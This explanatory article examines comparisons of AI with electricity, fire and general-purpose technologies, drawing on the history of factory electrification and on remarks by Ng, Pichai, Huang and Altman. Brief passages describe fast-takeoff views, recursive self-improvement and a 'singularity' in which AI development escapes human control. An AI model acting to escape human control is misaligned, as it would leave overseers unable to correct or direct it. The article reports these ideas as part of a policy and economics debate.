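# AI as electricity, as a general-purpose technology and as normal technology

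## What is claimed when AI is called electricity, a general-purpose technology or normal

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Since the 2010s many engineers, economists and officials have explained how AI will affect the world by comparing it with older technologies. Some compare it with electricity. Economists often class it as a "general-purpose technology", their term for the few inventions, such as steam engines and computers, that came to be used almost everywhere. The newest label, "normal technology", comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

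People who use these labels usually expect AI to change society gradually. Electricity took decades to change how people lived and worked, so they expect AI to take decades too, giving firms, schools and legislatures time to adjust. Many well-informed people think this is badly wrong. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarises their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. They expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, producing systems far more capable than any person and radically changing the world very soon after that. Williams doubts the speed and scale of this change but thinks they are right about its direction.

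### How a comparison carries a conclusion

In a policy paper, "AI is like electricity" is usually an argument, though elsewhere it can be a passing figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard form of such arguments. One thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or something close to it. With electricity as the source and AI as the target, the known resemblances might be that almost any industry has a use for them and that both keep getting cheaper. The further feature is that electricity took decades to spread, and the conclusion is that AI will too. Speakers often leave the audience to draw that conclusion, and as the psychologist Dedre Gentner notes in *Analogy* (2025), comparisons invite people to carry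 inferences over from one case to the other.

For an argument from analogy to be strong, the resemblances have to bear on the conclusion; having many of them is not enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, observed that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and guessed correctly that it would attract lightning. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", among line segments, yet nobody would infer that congruent lines gather in groups as swans do. Mary Hesse's 1966 account, which the encyclopedia entry discusses at length, requires a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential difference between the things compared.

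Hesse's two conditions are a good guide to the dispute over AI. If electricity was slow because owners had to redesign factories and retrain workers, the delay carries over to AI only to the extent that AI demands the same of its users. If it was slow because somebody had to build power stations and string wire, much less of the delay carries over, since AI reaches anybody who already has an internet connection. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests two possible essential differences: AI systems can already act without human intervention, and AI can speed up its own development in a way no earlier technology could.

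Calling AI a general-purpose technology differs slightly from comparing it with electricity. It places AI in a class and then applies to AI whatever held for the class. Aristotle called this pattern the argument from example, in which one draws a general rule from similar cases and applies it to a new one. The argument then no longer depends on the peculiarities of electricity, but somebody has to choose the class, and there are many to choose from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists options ranging from the invention of fire to climate change and first contact with aliens. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses nuclear weapons as the precedent for global controls on catastrophic risk, and the Industrial Revolution as the precedent for a turbulent but survivable reorganisation of work. Both precedents resemble AI in some respects, so resemblance alone is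 not enough to choose between the policies.

The choice of words has become a political matter. In September 2026 President Trump argued at the United Nations for saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A few days later, Amber Sinha (2026) responded in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such vocabulary misdirects public concern and derails the law.

### Ordinariness and magnitude

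People who say that AI is like electricity may be making either of two claims, neither of which implies the other. The claim of magnitude is that AI's effects will be as large as those of electricity or fire, or larger. An executive who makes the comparison to investors probably means that AI will remake every industry. The claim of ordinariness is that AI will behave like earlier technologies in how it spreads and how people govern it. An official who makes the comparison to calm a worried committee probably means that societies have absorbed powerful inventions before and will absorb this one in much the same way.

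A speaker can also call AI both important and ordinary without contradiction, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. An article in the magazine *Prospect* describes their view that people think of the world in terms of before and after electricity, yet electricity created no new species and required no thorough overhaul of law, economies and politics. The journalist Derek Thompson also stresses, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), that the two never called AI boring or unimportant. The word "normal" has still misled readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and they deny that they ever sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also treat ordinariness as two claims, one about the economy and one about safety, and defend them with largely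 separate arguments, so a reader can consistently accept the first and reject the second.

Some people accept only one of the two claims, magnitude and ordinariness. The outlook that Williams describes accepts magnitude without ordinariness, while someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet accepts ordinariness without magnitude. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places people on two related axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take bottlenecks, the steps that stay slow and limit the whole process however fast the others become. Company heads who predict a century of progress in a few years score high on transformation and low on bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. The paper labels this position "technological determinism". In the opposite corner,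 low on transformation and high on bottlenecks, are people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place themselves high on both axes.

### General-purpose technologies and how they spread

The usual definition, given by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, is that a general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which in the names of OpenAI's models stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines, electricity and semiconductors, so the term is not limited to machines.

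The third feature is the most economically interesting. Improving the technology makes it more worthwhile to invent new uses for it, and those new uses make further improvement more worthwhile. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI has all three features and draws the usual inference that its indirect effects may be far larger than its immediate contribution to productivity.

The three features that define a general-purpose technology do not include speed, safety or who stays in control. People associate these technologies with slow arrival because of the history of particular cases and theories built on that history. A person can therefore accept the classification and still expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

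To show which parts of technological change take time, economists divide it into stages, following Joseph Schumpeter. The Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* lists invention (the generation of new ideas), innovation (turning those ideas into products) and diffusion (the spread of the products among users). In AI, invention covers new methods and capabilities, and diffusion includes learning to use the products productively as well as buying them. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, creating the next version of a large language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. News about AI is mostly about invention, but the economic benefits come with diffusion. The stages overlap in practice. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and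 Diffusion*, stresses that what users learn during adoption feeds back into the design, so a product often keeps changing as it spreads.

Diffusion has a characteristic shape. Plot the share of eventual users who have adopted a technology against time and the line usually resembles a stretched S: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the supply of new users runs out. The classic study is of American farmers and hybrid corn. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, showed that three numbers are enough to summarise each region's curve: when it starts, how steeply it climbs and where it levels off. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic,

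share adopted at time t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, m the date of the midpoint and b the steepness. On Griliches's scale a steepness of 1 means that adoption climbs from 12 to 88 percent in four years, and a steepness of 0.5 means that the same climb takes eight.

All three numbers varied widely from place to place. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. The South was later partly because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality, and hardly any good ones for the South existed before the mid-1940s. The ceiling was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed was often unprofitable.

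Adoption can follow an S-curve quickly or slowly. Hall reports that the washing machine took more than forty years to spread from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than ten. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of the power in American factories in 1898 and nearly all of it by about 1940. The first few years of figures can show how fast adoption is multiplying but not where it will level off, because growth at the bottom of a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential.

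Some curves are much flatter than others because users differ in how much they stand to gain, many wait for the price to fall, and news of a product takes time to travel. For business technologies, Hall emphasises complementary investment, the spending on reorganisation, skills and equipment that a new technology needs before it pays off. She cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimating that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems is about ten times the cost of the hardware.

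### The vocabulary of a faster transition

People who expect something faster than electricity use different terms. An agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions. A tool acts only when somebody uses it. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This definition excludes chess programs, which outplayed every human long ago. *AI as IA* (2025) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term familiar, kept a separate category for such systems, which are superintelligent in one domain and useless outside it.

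Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans needed to make. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. (In studies of diffusion, "take-off" means the point where a product's adoption curve starts to rise sharply.) Some writers call the sharp turn after superintelligence arrives the "singularity", beyond which AI's development escapes human control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the complaint that, despite some efforts, nobody has investigated the assumptions behind this story in detail.

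Forecasts of a fast transition often come as growth rates, which are easy to underestimate. An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2 percent growth and about 2.6 years at 30 percent, roughly the point at which economists begin to speak of explosive growth. Over 35 years, an economy growing at 30 percent would expand nearly ten-thousandfold. Williams mentions one forecast of a century of technological progress within a decade. If we read this as a claim about output, a century of growth at 2 percent multiplies output about sevenfold, and an economy would have to grow by 22 percent a year to do that in ten years.

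### Three questions that divide the positions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, while the people Williams describes expect them very shortly after superintelligence arrives. This disagreement about how fast AI will spread is the most measurable one, but the number of people who have tried a chatbot is much weaker evidence about productivity than the number of firms that have reorganised around one.

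AI may be a tool that people use or an agent that acts, a question that never arose with electricity. If it remains a tool, the people and organisations that deploy it are responsible for what it does, and existing systems of liability, inspection and insurance can apply. If it is an agent, those systems may not be enough. The economics would also change, because an agent could do some of the work of fitting itself into an office, which earlier technologies left entirely to their users.

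Electric motors could not redesign the factories that housed them, but people disagree about whether better AI could remove the obstacles to its own spread. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie, and should lie, outside the systems, so better technical design will not overcome them. The opposing view is that a superintelligence would remove such limits. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Whether testing could become much faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation, depends partly on what AI can do and partly on what regulators will accept.

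## Factory electrification and the theory built on it, 1882 to 2008

Much of the case for expecting general-purpose technologies to arrive slowly rests on the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York began supplying customers on 4 September 1882. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* describes it as the country's first commercial central power station. The first factory to drive its machinery with electricity probably did so in 1883, but the large gains in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

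### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines. Because every machine needed a belt from overhead, the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, according to estimates from the time. When a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped.

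The first electric factories kept nearly all of this equipment and replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

In the 1890s some engineers began to divide machines into groups and give each group a short shaft and its own motor, which was called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let a department stop when it had no work or run alone at night, and it allowed new building shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's factory of 1897 had six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use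 by 20 to 25 percent. But Devine points out that fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the overhead shafts. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the others, and cranes could travel anywhere overhead. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that owners could build single-storey factories with lighter walls, where materials flowed from one end to the other. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University who collected reports from manufacturers, said in 1901 that output often rose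 by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works thought motors would have been worth installing even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

American factories acquired electric motors well before most of them reorganised around motors. Motors accounted for less than 5 percent of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929, but these figures include motors that only turned old shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine infers from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that it became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

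### Why the change took forty years

The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that engineers clearly saw by 1900 what electricity could do. One reason for the delay was that it made no sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. Elsewhere, owners often added motors to the existing shafting and kept the old engines as spare capacity. This lowered measured productivity because they were using more capital for much the same work. Devine reproduces figures showing that manufacturing output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half during the 1920s.

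Power was also expensive at first. According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Prices could fall because of steam turbines, large regional networks and political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns. Factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919, generating the rest themselves.

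Few people knew how to build an electric factory. Architects and electrical engineers learned one site at a time, and their knowledge soon reached competitors, so a firm that worked out a design could keep little of the return. The machines needed redesigning too. In 1904 an engineer called for machine tools to be completely redesigned around the motor, but a 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

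David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because old factories were still serviceable. If they are right, much of the delay came from America's old factory buildings rather than from electricity itself. A country with few factories, or an industry that was doubling in size, would have had much less reason to wait.

### Solow's remark and the surge of the 1920s

David was addressing a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had summed up in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, had averaged about 1.4 percent a year in the United States between 1929 and 1966. David gives a rate of 0.04 percent for 1966 to 1989, when businesses were buying computers in large numbers. Some economists blamed faulty statistics for this "productivity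 paradox", and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. David argued that a profound effect was still to come, because organisations had hardly begun to change.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David observes that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. In 1899, about two decades after Edison's lamp, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. David was writing about as long after the first microprocessor.

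Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David compared industries to see how much of this acceleration was associated with electricity. Productivity accelerated more where firms had installed more "secondary" motors, which drive tools and machines on the factory floor. On this basis, *The Dynamo & the Computer* associates about half of the acceleration, 2.5 of 5 percentage points, with the growth of motor capacity.

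David's estimate of half is based on a correlation across industries, and it looks rather high compared with what manufacturers reported at the time. If every factory had converted during the 1920s and gained 30 percent, the top of Crocker's range for usual gains, conversion would have raised productivity by 2.7 percent a year. But many factories converted earlier or later, so David's estimate requires larger gains than usual, or other improvements that tended to come with the motors.

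David and Wright found such an improvement in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and American laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and firms reorganised tasks along with their buildings. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages were as widespread among them as cheap power. David and Wright conclude that the boom needed both, and that the two developed largely separately. The timing of the payoff, which people usually take as the story's lesson, therefore depended partly on immigration law.

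David also notes a piece of algebra that makes late gains less surprising. Let s be the share of output that firms produce by a new method, and g the fraction by which the method cuts the cost of a unit. Average cost is then proportional to 1 − gs and productivity to 1/(1 − gs), so

growth rate of productivity = g × (rate at which s rises) / (1 − gs).

On a logistic adoption curve, the share of output that has switched, s, rises fastest at one half. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator keeps shrinking. For a method that cuts costs by 30 percent, the peak comes when about 54 percent of output has switched. Measured gains should therefore be small while a technology is still rare, however good it is. But the formula does not determine how long adoption takes, and the peak would come at 54 percent whether it took five years or fifty.

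### Inventors and users who wait for each other

David's reasons for the delay were mostly specific to factories. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whose 1995 definition of a general-purpose technology is now standard, gave a reason that should apply to all such technologies. In their model, a supplier decides how much to improve the technology, and firms in many other industries decide how much to invest in new uses for it. Progress on either side makes invention more worthwhile for the other, but each side pays the full cost of its own inventions and receives only part of the benefit.

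Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $6 million to develop and would bring in $10 million, half to the maker and half to the factories that buy it. Developing the motor would produce a net gain of $4 million, but the maker would lose $1 million and so would not develop it. A manufacturer who could invent a better factory layout may face the same problem, because part of the gain would go to the motor's maker. Users of motors also affect each other. A new use in printing enlarges the market for motors and so encourages improvements that help textile mills, but printers have no reason to consider that benefit.

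Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because each side may wait to see what the other does even when both would profit if both invested. The outcome, in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's phrase, is "too little, too late". Large customers, long contracts and firms that operate on both sides can reduce the problem. Detroit Edison, for example, had a reason to pay for its customers' engineering because it would sell them the power afterwards.

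Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg extended the theory in 1998 to cover the economy during the transition. When a new general-purpose technology appears in their model, it lacks the complementary components that would make it better than the old one. People leave production to develop these components, so output falls for a time and wages stagnate. Once enough components exist, firms switch to the new technology and growth picks up. The "productivity J-curve" that economists later applied to AI has a similar shape. In other models of general-purpose technologies, the slump results from obsolete skills and machinery, or from statistics that miss new kinds of investment.

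American history is only weak evidence for the slump. Manufacturing productivity did grow slowly before 1919, as the model predicts. But David notes that total factor productivity also grew slowly for most of the nineteenth century, when output per hour rose mainly because workers had more capital. The slow growth before 1919 may have continued that older pattern and had nothing to do with electricity. For the economy as a whole, David's long-run estimates show productivity growing almost as fast from 1890 to 1929 as from 1929 to 1966.

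### Doubts about the category

Theories of general-purpose technologies assume a definite set of them, but economists have not agreed on which technologies belong to it. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw thought the early definitions were too loose and proposed four criteria in 1998: wide scope for improvement, many uses, use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Their examples still ranged from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and included the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand" and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar counted about two dozen general-purpose technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants. They also denied that a new one has to bring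 a productivity slump or surge.

In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), the economic historian Alexander Field largely answered no. He found the criteria for a general-purpose technology too loose to settle which inventions qualify, and he thought that focusing on a few great inventions obscures how much growth comes from many smaller advances.

Ford's assembly line, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processing all spread through American industry in the 1920s. David and Wright accept that each might count as a general-purpose technology, but they treat all three as "tributary" to electricity, partly for brevity and a unified theme. Someone who counted them separately would credit electricity with less of the boom. Anyone calculating a typical delay for general-purpose technologies would also first have to decide which technologies to include.

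### What one case can establish about delay

Electrification shows that a technology can be useful, well understood and widely admired for decades before it raises productivity much. David used this history in 1990 to argue that disappointing productivity statistics did not prove computers useless. But he writes that the history does not imply that a productivity surge must follow, and that it gives no indication of how quickly computers will spread.

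Other countries electrified their factories faster than the United States. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied on steam for a shorter time and had caught up by the mid-1920s. David and Wright explain that latecomers could copy a developed system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. But fast adoption did not guarantee American rates of productivity growth. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the war but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that high schools contributed to American growth by supplying workers who could read, calculate and learn new routines.

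When factories replaced waterwheels with steam engines, Devine writes, they kept the same shafts and belts and needed nothing like the redesign that later came with electricity. Economists generally count steam as a general-purpose technology, so not every use of a general-purpose technology requires rebuilding the workplace.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity had that the old timetable was irrelevant. David disputed both the figures and the reasoning. In his view, the speed of the change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new technology, and price is only part of that. This is a good reply to Triplett, but it also means that forty years is no guide to another technology until somebody examines what its users would have to change. The change could take more or less than forty years. Old factories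 eventually wore out and had to be replaced, but a firm's records and procedures do not physically decay, as *The Dynamo & the Computer* points out, so time alone may never force the firm to redesign them.

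## Comparing AI with electricity and fire, 2014 to 2026

Most of the people who popularized the comparison with electricity were technologists and executives, and they said little about the forty years American factories took to benefit from electricity. They wanted to convey how many uses AI would have, how customers would buy it, or how important it would be.

### Kevin Kelly's grid

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, was already using the comparison in 2009. In *A New Kind of Mind*, he imagined people adding a little machine intelligence wherever they now use electricity, even in vending machines and shoes. He predicted that the change would be "hundreds of times more disruptive" than electrification, an extravagant claim.

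Kelly's better-known version appeared in *Wired* in October 2014. He argued that cheap parallel computing, huge collections of data and better algorithms had finally made AI useful. He expected a background service that customers would buy in whatever quantity they needed and notice only when it failed, not anything like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes his prediction that AI would be "supremely boring, even as it transforms the Internet, the global economy, and civilization."

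Kelly used "boring" to mean that AI would be a tool. He thought that nearly all the AI that people encountered in the following ten years would be narrowly specialized, and that engineers might deliberately keep consciousness out of their products. He wrote that the next 10,000 start-ups would add AI to some existing thing and could begin at once, so he did not mean that AI would arrive slowly.

In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly said that AI would spread as electricity had. He said that before the Industrial Revolution, people made everything with human or animal muscle. Engines then supplied "artificial power", and the grid carried it to every farm, where a farmer could add a motor to a hand pump to make an electric pump. AI would be delivered over the internet in the same way, and the farmer could add it to the pump to make a smart pump. Kelly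 said that Google was already selling AI at six cents for a hundred uses. He did not sell AI himself, though he made his living writing and speaking about the future of technology.

### Andrew Ng's "new electricity"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave the comparison its most familiar wording. On 25 January 2017, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he gave a talk at Stanford's business school titled *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*. He said he had been using the analogy for about half a year.

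Ng discussed electricity in only a few sentences. He said it had transformed transport, manufacturing (where it replaced steam), agriculture (he mentioned refrigeration) and health care about a hundred years earlier, and that AI would have "an equally large" effect on many industries. AI had already changed his own industry, he said, while logistics was about halfway through the change and health care was just starting. He had trouble naming any major industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years". He had thought hairdressing might be an exception, but a robotics professor told him she could build a robot for his particular haircut.

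Ng was therefore comparing the size of AI's effects to that of electricity's. "Several years" is much less time than factories took to electrify, so he can't have meant that AI would follow the same timetable.

The AI Ng had in mind was also quite limited. He said almost all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, in which software learns from many examples of an input A paired with the correct response B, and can then produce B from a new A. A spam filter takes an email and returns yes or no. A speech recogniser takes a recording and returns a transcript. Perhaps the most lucrative system used facts about a user and an advertisement to predict whether the user would click. Ng told Baidu's product managers that AI could do, now or soon, anything a typical person can do with at most one second of thought, though he admitted this rule of thumb was imperfect.

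He thought data and skilled people were scarce, but algorithms were not, because the leading laboratories published theirs. Baidu had trained its speech recogniser on 50,000 hours of audio, and its face recogniser on 200 million images when the largest academic projects used about 15 million. He had no idea how a team of five or ten people could match that. Skilled people were even scarcer than data, because somebody had to work out where AI fitted into each business, what A and B should be and where to get the examples.

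Ng made his best-known remark about the danger of AI in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, two years before the Stanford talk. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. He used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars that December, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), and used Mars again in the Stanford talk.

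The Mars remark fits Ng's picture of AI as electricity. If AI is a large collection of spam filters and speech recognisers, none of them has a purpose that could turn against people, and Ng saw no clear path from such software to a sentient machine. But this argument covers only the AI of the time, and Ng himself said that the future might be different. It also treats sentience as the danger, although a machine might do great harm without feeling anything. At Stanford, he said that the necessary breakthrough might take decades, centuries or millennia, and that he did not know. A problem that might arrive within decades deserves more attention than overcrowding on Mars. Ng accepted that a few people should study it (he suggested ten in the United States) but complained that far too much money was already going to it.

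He thought AI would have an unusual effect on jobs. In 2015 he feared that it would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and at Stanford he accused people who talked about evil AI of distracting from this problem. He wanted governments to pay the unemployed to study. His worry seems to have been sincere, but it also suited him as a co-founder of Coursera, which sells online courses. Coursera later used the slogan on its blog for business customers, in *AI is the New Electricity for Business & Society*.

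### Sundar Pichai on fire

A year after Ng's talk, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a larger claim when he compared AI with electricity. He was speaking at a town hall in San Francisco, where the journalists Kara Swisher and Ari Melber interviewed him and the head of YouTube. The date was 19 January 2018, since Vator reported that the event took place on a Friday and Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) appeared the next day. MSNBC broadcast the interview a week later.

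Pichai called AI one of the most important things humanity was working on, and "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". People who repeat the line usually leave out "I don't know", which makes an offhand remark sound like a considered ranking. They also tend to leave out his next point, which Prakash (2023) recalls in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*. Pichai said that fire "kills people, too", and that humanity had to overcome its downsides before it could benefit.

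Pichai's remark is mainly about how important AI is, but it also mildly suggests that AI's dangers are ordinary: people learned to manage fire, so they can learn to manage AI. That reassures only people who expect AI accidents to resemble fires. Cities learned fire safety largely by rebuilding after fires, which works when each disaster is local and leaves survivors who can improve the building codes. Pichai wanted more than this kind of learning. In Davos a few days later, he repeated the comparison, called on countries to "demilitarize AI" and wanted international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018).

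He said much the same in Davos in January 2020 and on the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether historians would one day rank AI as the greatest multiplier of productivity ever invented. Pichai wondered whether he was biased towards the present, but stood by his claim. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, his reasons were that AI was progressing very fast, that its ceiling was unclear, and that it was "recursively self-improving" and so would speed up the creation of new things, including AI itself. Electricity had none of these properties. Anyone who accepts these reasons for ranking AI above electricity therefore has reason to doubt that electricity's history is a guide to AI's.

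Pichai (2026) used tamer wording at a summit in India in February, describing AI as "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes" and a powerful tool. Google has an obvious interest in all of these descriptions. Gizmodo Australia (2018) pointed out that AI had been a big part of Google's pitch for its phones, and that Swisher had said on stage that Google employed more AI researchers than anyone else.

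### Meters and factories

Ng had been addressing future users of AI, who wanted to know what it would do to their industries. By 2025, the companies building AI's infrastructure were comparing AI to electricity to explain their own business.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train and run much of the world's AI. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei on 19 May 2025, he described AI as infrastructure that, "just like the internet, just like electricity, needs factories", and said that such factories were essentially what Nvidia now built (NVIDIA, 2025). He meant data centres, and explained that energy goes into them and valuable "tokens" come out (Geek Culture, *Computex 2025*, 2025). A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or produces, and AI companies charge by the token. Huang was comparing the scale of AI with that of electricity, since he expected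 every country and industry to need these factories and the chips that go in them.

At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he foresaw intelligence as "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would "buy from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He also hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while conceding that it "didn't quite work" there. The remark spread again on social media in May, and Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* (2026) reports that critics found it dystopian and asked who would control the supply. Their worry is reasonable, because governments usually regulate what an electric utility may charge and require it to serve everyone in its area, while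 OpenAI sets its own prices and chooses its customers.

Selling AI as a utility, as Altman described, is an ordinary business model, but he expected AI's effects to be enormous. On another occasion he said that, given the size of AI's likely economic impact, the government would probably end up as "the insurer of last resort". OpenAI's executives later backed away from the idea of a federal guarantee. The company had reason to attract infrastructure investors. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $13 billion and cited a report that it might lose $14 billion in 2026.

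This version of the comparison does bear on how fast AI can spread. AI may not need new wires, but Huang and Altman were both saying that it needs its own equivalent of power stations to supply computing. If demand outgrows that supply, suppliers must charge more or turn customers away, and Gizmodo notes that OpenAI had just abandoned a planned expansion in Texas over financing. Still, a shortage of computing would delay AI for a different reason from the main one that delayed electricity in American factories.

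### How well the comparison fits

Sellers can meter both electricity and AI, and a lower price makes more uses of either worthwhile. But power was a minor expense for American factories, while AI can compete with workers, whose wages are a far larger share of most firms' costs. Ng said that AI would be in direct competition with many people for their jobs. A fall in the price of AI could therefore matter more, and sooner, than a fall in the price of power did.

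**Generality.** The same electric current can run a loom or a refrigerator. The AI Ng described was general only as a method. A speech recogniser could not read X-rays, and each new use needed its own data and specialists. In this respect, "the new electricity" was a rather poor description in 2017. It is a better one now, because a single large language model can translate, write software and summarise contracts for customers who have never trained a model.

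**Standardisation.** A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, so a factory owner can change supplier without touching the machines. A token is only a unit of billing, and a thousand tokens from a strong model may solve a problem that a million from a weak one would not. In 2014 Kelly wrote of a utility that would supply as much IQ as the customer wanted, but two years later he undermined that image by saying it was "completely wrong" to think of intelligence as a single quantity. More recently, in Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, he compared our understanding of intelligence with Isaac Newton's mistaken ideas about electricity. He suspects that intelligence is a compound of elements that nobody has yet identified, which would mean that nobody knows what to measure when selling it.

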